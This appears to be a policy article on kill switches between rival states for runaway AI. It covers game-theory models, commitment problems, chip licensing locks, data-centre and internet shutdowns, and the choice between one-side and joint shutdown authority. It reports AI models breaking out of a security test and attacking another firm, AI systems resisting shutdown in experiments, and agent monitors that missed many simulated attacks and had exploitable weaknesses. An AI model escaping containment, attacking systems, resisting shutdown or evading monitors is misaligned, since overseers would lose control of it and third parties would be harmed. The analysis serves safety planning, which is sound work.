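# Mutual AI kill switches between rival states: how they would work and whether they would hold

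## What a mutual kill switch is and why rivals might want one

A mutual kill switch is an agreed arrangement that lets rival states stop specified artificial intelligence (AI) systems on one side or both. It is meant to deal with runaway AI, meaning a system that acts outside the control of the people and the state responsible for it. Most of the discussion concerns the United States and China, and much of it draws on nuclear arms control.

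Suppose that an American laboratory loses control of an AI system, which spreads to outside computers and starts to interfere with the network China uses to command its nuclear weapons. Nobody in Washington ordered this. The White House tells Beijing that it was an accident and that engineers are shutting the system down. Chinese leaders then have to judge, perhaps within minutes, whether this is true and, if so, whether the Americans can and will shut down what may be their most valuable system. An American president would face the same questions if a Chinese laboratory lost control of its system.

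Security experts from both countries have put cases like this to their governments. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, warned that the affected country might struggle to tell whether the incident was accidental or ordered, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Even companies in the same country have had this trouble. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 models belonging to the American developer OpenAI broke out of a security test and attacked another firm, which went to the police before it knew whose AI was responsible. The US and China also have little goodwill toward each other, and each sees the other as the problem, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

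### Four forms of the switch

The simplest remedy is a purely national switch, where each state builds and keeps sole control of the means to stop its own systems. This is useful whatever the rival does, and it would let Washington end the emergency in the example. But it would not ease Beijing's doubts, since China would still be relying on an American promise to use the switch.

Under reciprocal control, each state can stop the other's AI systems on its own decision. Beijing, for example, could stop American systems without having to believe or wait for anyone else. The drawback is that either Beijing or Washington could also stop the other's systems when nothing had gone wrong.

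Joint control requires both states to consent, either to a shutdown or to continued operation. If a shutdown needs both states' consent, neither can lose its systems against its will, but a slow or stubborn government can block a shutdown that the other urgently needs. If continued operation needs both states' consent, either can stop the systems by withholding it, which works much like reciprocal control.

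A coupled shutdown stops both sides' AI systems together. This removes most of the temptation to use it against a rival, because a government that did so would lose its own AI at the same moment. The drawback is that a shutdown prompted by one side's accident also stops the blameless side's systems. A shutdown triggered without a real emergency would also harm two economies instead of one.

### Where the idea comes from

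*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes the broadest version, an "Off Switch" consisting of the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to halt dangerous AI development and deployment on demand. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a likely cause of human extinction. They would like the world to use the switch, possibly for decades. Since there is no consensus for that, they mainly ask governments to build the capacity in advance to keep the option open.

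Barnett and Scher leave much of the design unsettled. The US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states might control the switch. It might have several levels, with halts of different lengths covering different kinds of AI work. They also ask how to balance false alarms against failures to shut down in a real emergency. One possible minimum version would work only inside the United States, which they think might be enough for a short pause if American companies had a large lead. If the lead were small or nonexistent, they argue, the pause would have to include China.

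*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) comes closer to describing a switch that rivals hold over each other. It examines the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a proposed tamper-resistant processor on an AI chip that proves or enforces how the chip is used. One use it lists is a mutual veto. In the simplest version, each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power through an operating licence, a signed permission that expires and that a chip needs to keep working. A narrower veto, covering only training runs that push the frontier, would do less damage but would be harder to build.

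Aarne and Petrie expect a lagging state to use the veto as leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology, rather than to exercise it regularly. They compare the result to a milder version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which states deter each other by threatening sabotage. Their veto guards against a rival that gets too far ahead, whereas Barnett and Scher mainly fear the AI itself. The same chip locks could serve either purpose, so a government that agreed to them for safety could not be sure that its rival shared that purpose.

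As of December 2026, no mutual kill switch is in force between the United States and China. The nearest thing is the channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes it as little more than an open line between two senior officials. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

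### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Whether rivals would sign such an agreement and keep to it depends on what each expects to gain by racing ahead. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard descriptions of this problem, and a small model by Aarne and Petrie produces both.

In a simple model, each state gets 100 points if both keep an agreement to restrain AI and the balance of power stays as it is. If they race instead, the winner gets 150 points and the loser gets none. A race also has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, which leaves both with nothing. A state that breaks the agreement first has a 75 per cent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 150 × (1 − *p*) × 0.75 and its rival's is 150 × (1 − *p*) × 0.25. If both race from the start, each has an even chance of winning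 and expects 150 × (1 − *p*) × 0.5.

Now suppose both governments put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Risk of catastrophe 5% | B keeps the agreement | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 100, 100 | 36, 107 |
| **A races** | 107, 36 | 71, 71 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B keeps the agreement (107 against 100) or races (71 against 36). The same is true for B, so both race and get 71 each, when they could have had 100 each by keeping the agreement. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing course alone.

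Raise the risk to 30 per cent and leave everything else as it was.

| Risk of catastrophe 30% | B keeps the agreement | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 100, 100 | 26, 79 |
| **A races** | 79, 26 | 53, 53 |

This is a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. If B keeps the agreement, A now prefers to keep it too, because keeping it yields 100 and racing yields 79, but A still prefers to race if B races. The two equilibria are therefore that both states keep the agreement or both race, and which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. With these numbers, the game becomes a stag hunt at a risk of about 11 per cent.

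Robert Jervis applied both games to arms races in 1978. He argued, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts, that states can arm against each other even when all of them prefer peace, because no higher authority exists to enforce their promises. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is a stag hunt because it risks great-power war and loss of control. They conclude that a state in a stag hunt needs only enough confidence that its rival will cooperate, and that it needs less as racing grows more dangerous. In their tables, a state facing a 30 per cent risk should keep the agreement if it thinks its rival is more than about 55 per cent likely to do the same. At a 50 per cent risk, the figure drops to 30 per cent. Inspections could therefore be fairly unreliable and still give each state enough confidence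 to keep the agreement.

That argument is sound only if both governments believe in the danger. Suppose one puts the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 30. The less worried government races whatever its rival does. The more worried one, if it foresees this, races as well, since 53 is better than 26. The payoffs are also matters of judgement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) arrives at a stag hunt after raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation lowers the risk of military escalation. Racing alone is worth 3 in the same table, so without that adjustment a state whose rival held back would have been indifferent between restraint and racing. Aarne and Petrie concede as a weakness that they count defeat by a rival as no better than destruction by AI. Most states would surely prefer defeat, and correcting for this makes racing look somewhat better.

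Rival governments have no use for a mutual kill switch if they think they would both do better by being reckless, which may be the case when the risk of catastrophe is very low. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which, with no risk of catastrophe, two reckless players both do better than two careful ones, a situation game theorists call Deadlock. Careful play earns each side 59 points in total, and reckless play earns 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, so mutual caution earns more only once the risk passes roughly 13 per cent.

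Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add the fact that one state is usually ahead. In their model the outcome depends on the cost of losing control, the size of the winner's advantage, the gap between the two states and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. Four situations result:

- In "Safe Harmony" both states fear catastrophe so much that each would pause regardless of the other, and national switches would do.
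- In "Preemption" both race. It includes the prisoner's dilemma and is most likely when the two are nearly level.
- "Trust" is the stag hunt.
- In "Subversion" the leader would like to pause, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. A leader in that position would need some way of stopping the laggard.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern in a model where two competitors continuously adjust their speed. In the kind of equilibrium they study, the competitors race when the danger is low, hold back when it is high, and may do either in a middle range. The competitors in the model are firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when each side can hide its newest capabilities for a while, because a side that cheats can build a bigger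 lead before the other responds.

A kill switch could change the game by lowering the payoff for breaking the agreement. In the first table, which assumes a 5 per cent risk, racing alone had a payoff of 107 because the state that broke the agreement had a 75 per cent chance of winning. If its rival could disable many of its chips soon after detecting the breach, that chance would shrink. At 60 per cent, the payoff for breaking the agreement falls to 86, less than the 100 for keeping it. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, even if neither state becomes more afraid of AI. The argument assumes that the switch works against a state that has been preparing to cheat.

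### Credible commitment and the commitment problem

A state may need a switch because its rival's promise to stop a dangerous system may not be credible. A credible commitment is a promise that rivals believe because keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced this test in 1975, asking whether carrying out a promise would be rational at the moment it fell due. An American promise to destroy a runaway system might well fail the test, because by then the system could be the country's best military asset, and officials might prefer to gamble on regaining control of it. Thomas Schelling had already described a way around this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he argued that a party to a bargain can gain by giving up its own freedom to back out.

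The harder case is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails, even though both sides prefer it, because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) made this a standard explanation of war.

Two equally strong states divide 100 units of wealth and influence every year. A war would settle the division for good. Each state would expect to win half, minus 10 units a year in lasting damage, leaving it with 40. An even split gives each 50, so both prefer peace. But next year one state will have an AI that raises its expected share in a war from half to nine tenths. The weaker state could then expect 10 units from fighting, minus 10 in damage, leaving it with nothing, so it would have to accept any offer.

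Over ten years, the weaker state would get about 400 from going to war now and at most 100 from waiting, even if the stronger state handed over everything in the first year. So it attacks, although sharing equally for ten years would have given each state 500. Neither side has misjudged anything. The stronger state may even be sincere when it promises to keep sharing equally, but next year it will have no reason to keep that promise.

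Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this reasoning to a United States that pulls far ahead in AI and wants to reassure its adversaries. Penalties that look heavy today, such as a loss of reputation, may look trivial to a country once it is overwhelmingly powerful. Its intentions can also shift, because governments change and because power changes the people who hold it. Patell and Guest conclude that public pledges alone are unlikely to reassure anyone in the most extreme case, though reassurance becomes easier if adversaries doubt that such dominance is possible. Katzke and Futerman think no realistic commitment between states can outweigh the stakes when a state believes its survival is in question, and they favor verification instead.

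These objections only partly apply to a switch that the rival controls. Such a switch resembles what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, a step after which the stronger state would find it difficult or impossible to crush its adversaries, even if its leaders later wanted to. In the example, the weaker state could risk waiting a year if it knew it would still be able to shut down the AI behind the other's new strength.

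But it would have to be sure of that. In a year, the stronger state could turn its AI's work into weapons that run without the data centres, making the switch useless. A state able to make its own chips could also start producing them without the lock. Aarne and Petrie expect such an exit to be gradual, giving the other side a chance to react.

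## What can be switched off, and how fast

A state can stop an AI system at several points, from the online service through which people use it to the electricity that runs it. The narrower switches work quickly and do little other damage, but they stop a system only if it is still where its developer put it. The wider ones can stop copies elsewhere, but they also stop much that has nothing to do with AI.

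| Target | Who holds the switch | Time to take effect | What else stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model's online service | The developer, or its government by legal order | Hours | All the work customers do with the model | Copied weights, openly released models |
| An agent's accounts and credentials | The company running the agent | Minutes, after someone notices | Other work on the same accounts | Agents with other accounts, copies elsewhere |
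| Chips under operating licences | Whoever signs the licences | Until current licences run out, probably days | Other work on the same chips | Chips without the lock, unregistered chips |
| A data centre's power or network | The operator, or the state where it stands | Minutes, after the decision | Every other customer of the data centre | Copies in other places |
| The internet | Nobody alone | A day or more, if it works at all | Payments, traffic control, emergency services | Private and satellite links, copies already in place |

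A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model on their own computers, so turning off the developer's service does not stop copied or openly released models.

### The online service and the order of 12 June 2026

The United States used the narrowest kind of switch on Friday, June 12, 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern time, the American developer Anthropic received a government order to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and the more tightly controlled Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in response. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*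 at 12:25 the next morning, about seven hours after the order arrived.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, but never this broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and cited two powers, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence for exports that might serve military intelligence in countries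 such as China and Russia.

Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, although Commerce's order concerned foreigners. The order did not require a shutdown for the general public, as the CADE project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, and Americans could lawfully have kept using the models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic's older models kept running.

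The government was worried that a jailbreak could get past Fable 5's safeguards and give users the hacking abilities of the underlying Mythos model. Anthropic objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that other companies' public models could find the same software flaws. Some observers suspected a political motive, because the Trump administration had been in open dispute with the company since February. Kahn reports that Dean Ball, who had briefly served in that administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme national-security caution. If a former official could not tell, Beijing would probably have struggled to as well.

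The order's legal basis was also uncertain. People who use Fable 5 get answers to their questions but never see the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department had previously treated using software remotely as a service outside export controls, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call such use an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

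Turning the models back on took longer than turning them off. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. On 30 June he wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Global access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July, 19 days after the order (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

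A government can therefore shut down a commercial AI service worldwide within hours by sending one letter, provided that the company obeys. This is only weak evidence that a government could stop a runaway AI, because Fable 5 was running where Anthropic had put it and did not resist being shut down. Anthropic also kept the weights, which allowed it to restore the service, and the order did not stop its American staff from using the models internally. A rival state would have seen customers lose access, but could not have known whether the company was still running the models internally.

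### Agents, accounts and credentials

Companies have also built ways to stop AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes several, including OpenAI's. After its models broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI overhauled its procedures. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI believes this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, and it wants to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

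MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and to block the credentials an agent needs to work. Halting one agent does little harm to the business, but halting the whole account stops every legitimate task running on it.

All these brakes depend on someone noticing the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring over ten trials with 40 simulated attacks designed for the test. Axios reports that the monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. Even a perfect switch would have gone unused in those 20, half of the total. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, then spent three weeks attacking the monitoring and found several weaknesses Anthropic hadn't known about. The company has since fixed only some of them.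 Blocking one set of credentials also doesn't stop an agent that has obtained another set, or a copy running on somebody else's machines.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that automatic brakes are best suited to accidents. If many agents interact too fast for people to follow, for example, a circuit breaker ends the trouble by cutting the links between them. An AI working against its operators can adapt to a fixed response, so Gruetzemacher proposes a planned series of increasingly severe steps, which people would have to authorise: first isolating the system, then shutting down networks and computing facilities, and finally power and industrial production. Some AI systems have resisted shutdown in experiments, which is one reason Gruetzemacher wants governments to plan for that case.

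### Chips under operating licences

The developer, its customers or its government control the switches described so far. A rival that wants its own switch, or at least one that the other side cannot quietly leave unused, needs a mechanism closer to the hardware. The main proposal is an expiring operating licence.

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would block the chip unless it had up-to-date software and, where the rules required one, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS mainly wanted to enforce American export controls by making smuggled chips stop working once nobody renewed their licences. It also thought the modules could later help enforce international agreements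 on AI.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. The process has six steps:

1. A security circuit on the chip generates a long random number, which it will use only once.
2. The chip's owner sends the number to the licensing authority.
3. The authority uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number, and sends it back.
4. The circuit checks the signature against a public key built into the chip. An old licence fails this check, because it belongs to a different number.
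5. If the licence is valid, the circuit adds a set amount to the chip's usage allowance, which then falls with every operation.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks a function that the chip cannot work without. Turning the chip off and on again also resets the allowance to zero.

Engineers call this a dead man's switch because it trips when a signal stops coming, without a command from the authority. Petrie chose this approach because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, disconnected from the internet or in an unknown place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that an offline chip can still receive its licence if someone brings it on a physical drive.

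A licence can also last for a fixed time instead of a fixed amount of computing. That gives a definite deadline, but the chip needs a clock that its owner cannot turn back. Counting operations requires no clock, though a chip left on but idle keeps its allowance for later.

How fast the switch works depends on how long each licence lasts. Suppose a million chips hold seven-day licences, with renewals spread evenly across the week. If the authority stops signing on a Monday morning, about 143,000 chips stop each day, and the last ones run until the following Monday. Daily licences would stop all the chips within 24 hours, but a day-long network failure would also stop them all. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days, to give engineers time to restore communications. This is fast enough to interrupt a training run that takes months, but far too slow for an emergency in which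 leaders have only minutes to decide.

If a licence covers all use of a chip, losing it also stops the chip's harmless work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that the chip could always allow a basic set of safe actions, or could require approval only for certain activities, such as a particular training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a budget of computation and requiring its user to apply for more when the budget runs out. Small projects could then continue, while large training runs would need repeated approval.

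The lock must also withstand the chip's owner, who may be a state with its own chip engineers. Petrie would put thousands of separate security circuits on each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the parts they control. Ten thousand such circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Petrie mainly considers attacks by a secret billion-dollar project outside government. A kill switch between rival states would have to handle what Petrie treats as the more ambitious case, a state that openly tries to unlock its chips.

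The secret signing keys are another weak point. Anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroyed every copy, the chips would never work again. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several parties must cooperate to sign, which leaves open who those parties should be.

CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading companies could take from 18 months to four years to harden the technology, so work begun at once would have finished between mid-2025 and early 2028. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) judged that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to be robust, and warned that correcting a flaw might mean replacing millions of expensive chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, July 2025)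 gave control through chip hardware its lowest grade for readiness, reserved for measures without even a working prototype. Petrie's design followed in September, as a proposal for future chips. In 2026 Axios was still repeating the CNAS warning that existing versions need hardening against determined attackers.

A weaker version might work on chips already in use. Manufacturers could add a licence check by updating the firmware, the basic software built into a chip. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this is very unlikely to hold against a state, but could be effective if security cameras or other devices revealed any tampering. The other side would need physical access to the data centres to install the cameras or other devices.

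Unlike turning off a developer's service, licences would stop a stolen or openly released model as easily as an authorised one, as long as it was running on locked chips. They would not affect chips made before the lock existed, chips from factories outside the agreement or chips hidden from inspectors. Most personal computers would also be unaffected, because CNAS would apply the lock mainly to specialised data-centre chips.

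### Data centres and chip factories

Closing a data centre needs no new technology, and Barnett and colleagues give controls at this level their highest grade for technological readiness. The operator can shut the machines down, and the host state can order it to do so or send in the police. Cutting the outside power supply may not be enough, since large data centres usually have batteries and generators. Disconnecting the network is a milder step that keeps the system from reaching anything outside and leaves it intact for investigators, but the system goes on running.

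The side effects of a shutdown depend on what else the data centre does. One that only trains AI models can close without much harm to anyone but its owner. Closing a whole region of data centres could do much wider harm. One cluster in Loudoun County, Virginia, carried an estimated 50 to 70 per cent of all internet traffic in 2016, according to *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND.

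A shutdown works only if the authorities know where the system is. Barnett and colleagues think that shutting down an AI is fairly straightforward while it remains in data centres, but that if it has spread to personal computers, finding all the copies could be "very difficult or effectively impossible". They suggest tracing copies through their internet addresses, and slowing the spread by having cloud providers, online banks and freelance-work websites check that their customers are real people. Somani, Friedman and colleagues warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Gruetzemacher adds that the authorities must remove the threat before they restore networks and power, or they will face the same threat again.

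Barnett and colleagues mainly ask what governments would need for a lasting halt to dangerous AI development, and emergency shutdown is only a small part of what they cover. They list measures in six groups: locating chips, controlling chip manufacture, monitoring chip use, monitoring developers in other ways, keeping models and methods from spreading, and restricting research. The table uses their readiness grades.

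| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| High: no technological hurdle | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, closing chip factories, limiting the open release of models |
| Medium: needs significant effort | Moving AI chips into a few registered data centres, protecting model weights from theft, watching AI research |
| Low: no working prototype | Controlling or locating chips through their own hardware, controlling personal computers, making models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses |

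The grades measure technology and leave out politics, so tracking individual researchers also gets a high grade, although many governments would find it very hard to justify. Barnett and colleagues find that most of the halt plans they examine rely on some low-graded measures.

Closing chip factories may be the easiest switch for rivals to verify. Only a few dozen factories make the most advanced chips, and each state could tell from satellite images and electricity use whether the other's had closed. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so a halt in production would prevent most of that growth. Chips already in use would be unaffected, so a halt could delay a dangerous system that hasn't been built yet but wouldn't help against one that has already escaped.

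### The internet and other last resorts

Closing individual data centres may not stop a runaway AI that has spread around the world. Vermeer examines three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice: shutting down the internet, setting off electromagnetic pulses and releasing specialised AI to fight the runaway system. He finds none of them reliable, even assuming a threat so severe that leaders would accept enormous damage to stop it.

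The internet has no central switch. One way to shut it down would be to attack the system that networks use to share routes for data. If all the largest network companies withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and automatic safeguards would probably start to reverse the change.

Another approach would be to attack the domain name system, which turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Washington might be able to get all of them to act. But other computers hold copies of the root servers' records, so most name lookups would start to fail only after about a day. A capable AI could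 also use the numerical addresses directly.

The third approach is to disconnect the physical links. More than 1,000 exchange points connect the world's networks, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Closing the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and cutting key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private connections would still carry some of it, and disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. All three approaches would also hamper the people trying to coordinate a response. At best, they would contain the AI without removing it from the computers it had already reached.

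A nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can create damaging voltages in wires and circuits below. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would therefore take 50 to 100 weapons, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody can be sure how much they would destroy. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and large computing facilities may be among the better-shielded targets. The pulse might do more harm to the power grid that people depend on than to the AI. Worse, other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like the start of a nuclear attack and might retaliate.

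The specialised AI could take two forms. "Digital vermin" would be programs that copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the runaway AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the runaway AI's copies. Vermeer considers both more promising than the other options, but highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI might have whole data centres to run on, while the runaway AI had to use whatever computing power it could find. But the hunter/killer AI might need so much independence to win that people could lose control of it too.

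Vermeer concludes that governments would do better to plan for coordinated action, with each country taking rapid steps at home, than to rely on one country acting for the whole world. This is the strongest practical argument for an agreement on shutdowns. China could close a data centre on its own territory within minutes of deciding to, whereas the United States would need a cyberattack, sabotage or a missile to close it without China's consent.

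## Who can stop the systems and who can restart them

Two governments that wanted a joint defence against runaway AI would have to decide whether either could order a shutdown alone or both had to consent. Letting either act alone leads to more false trips (shutdowns without a real emergency), while requiring both to consent leads to more missed trips (real emergencies without a shutdown).

### One vote or two

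Suppose an incident looks alarming, and the United States and China each judge independently whether to call for a shutdown. Each has a probability *a* of calling for one when nothing is wrong and a probability *b* of missing a real emergency.

Suppose each government independently mistakes a safe situation for an emergency with probability *a* and misses a real emergency with probability *b*. If either government can trip the switch alone, the probability of a false trip is 1 − (1 − *a*)², because one mistake is enough, and the probability of a missed trip is *b*², because both must miss the emergency. If both must agree, the probability of a false trip is *a*², because both must make the mistake, and the probability of a missed trip is 1 − (1 − *b*)², because one government's oversight is enough.

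Suppose each government trips the switch in 5 per cent of harmless incidents (*a*) and fails to trip it in 30 per cent of real emergencies (*b*). If either can trip the switch alone, there will be false trips in 9.75 per cent of harmless incidents and missed trips in 9 per cent of real emergencies. If both must agree, false trips fall to 0.25 per cent, but missed trips rise to 51 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for one government acting alone.

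Whether either government should be able to shut AI down alone, or both should have to agree, depends on how rare real emergencies are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 alarming incidents are real. If either side could act alone, there would be about 97 needless shutdowns and about one missed emergency. If both had to agree, there would be two or three needless shutdowns and about five missed emergencies. Letting either side act alone therefore catches about four more emergencies but adds about 94 needless shutdowns. That is worthwhile if a missed emergency is more than about 22 times as bad as a needless shutdown. If only one incident in 1,000 is real, a missed emergency would have to be more than about 226 times as bad.

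In practice the two governments' errors would be correlated. Both might rely on the same logs from the company that lost control, or on similar monitoring software, and an AI that could hide from one could probably hide from the other. If the correlation is *r*, the probability that both governments make the same mistake rises from *p*² to *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is either *a* or *b*. With a correlation of 0.5, either-side control misses 19.5 per cent of emergencies instead of 9, and the joint rule misses 40.5 per cent instead of 51. The choice of rule therefore matters less as the correlation rises.

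The government that owns the escaped AI would be more likely than its rival to overlook an emergency, because it has more to lose from a shutdown. If the owner overlooks half of all real emergencies and the rival independently overlooks a fifth, a rule that requires both to agree to a shutdown would miss 60 per cent, which is worse than letting the owner decide alone.

More states could share the decision, with a shutdown requiring votes from *k* of the *n* states. A false trip then requires at least *k* states to vote for a shutdown by mistake, and a missed trip requires at least *n* − *k* + 1 states to fail to vote for one that is needed. The table uses the same error rates and again assumes that errors are independent.

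| Votes needed for a shutdown | False trips when nothing is wrong | Missed trips in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 9.75% | 9% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 51% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 21.6% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 65.7% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 16.3% |

Requiring two votes out of five does better on both counts than requiring one out of two. But this depends on three more states being as well informed as Washington and Beijing and deciding independently. The vote of an ally that relied on American intelligence would mostly duplicate the American vote.

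Chips under operating licences stop unless someone keeps signing, so an agreement must also settle what happens when a state does not sign. If every state must sign, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing. Aarne and Petrie suggest instead that a licence from any one of several major states should be enough, so that chips would stop only if all those states refused to sign.

### Keys and codes for nuclear weapons

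Britain and the United States faced a similar choice in January 1957, when the United States offered to base Thor ballistic missiles in Britain. The Americans wanted their own servicemen to run the sites, which was politically awkward for the British government, according to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*. Under the deal they struck that March, Royal Air Force crews operated the missiles, but the United States kept control of the warheads, as the US McMahon Act required.

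The Royal Air Force kept the missiles under dual-key control (Institute for Security and Technology, 2020). A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither government could fire alone.

Britain owned and manned the Thor missiles, apart from a small American force that looked after the warheads, according to a minister's written answer to the House of Lords (Hansard, 1983). Lord Kennet had asked what a similar British "finger on the safety catch" would cost for American cruise missiles. Britain had no key to the cruise missiles, only an American undertaking to make any decision to fire them jointly.

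Under a dual-key arrangement, a host country's soldiers could take the American key by overpowering the few Americans guarding a warhead. A permissive action link (PAL) puts the American veto inside the weapon, using a lock that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. The troops who have the weapon do not know the code and receive it only when their superiors authorise firing. Designers bury the lock deep in the weapon to make it very hard to bypass. Later types also disable the weapon after a few wrong codes.

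On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy ordered PALs for NATO through the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which committed the government to buying them for all nuclear weapons it had sent or would send to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. In March 1963 the US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) ranked the programme among the government's most urgent.

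The computer scientist Steven Bellovin lists some of the dangers behind the order in his lecture slides (Bellovin, 2004). The Soviet Union was extremely afraid of the Germans, Washington did not fully trust the French, and Greece and Turkey were hostile to each other. Congress was also pressing for firmer American control over the weapons in Europe. The military strongly opposed the locks at first, partly because it resented the suggestion that its officers could not be trusted and partly because it feared that a PAL would make the weapons less reliable. NATO's communications in Europe were vulnerable, and a Soviet attack might have destroyed the weapons before anyone could authorise their use. In the table's terms, the generals were worried about the high rate of missed trips that comes with requiring one more consent.

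### What Washington shared and what it withheld

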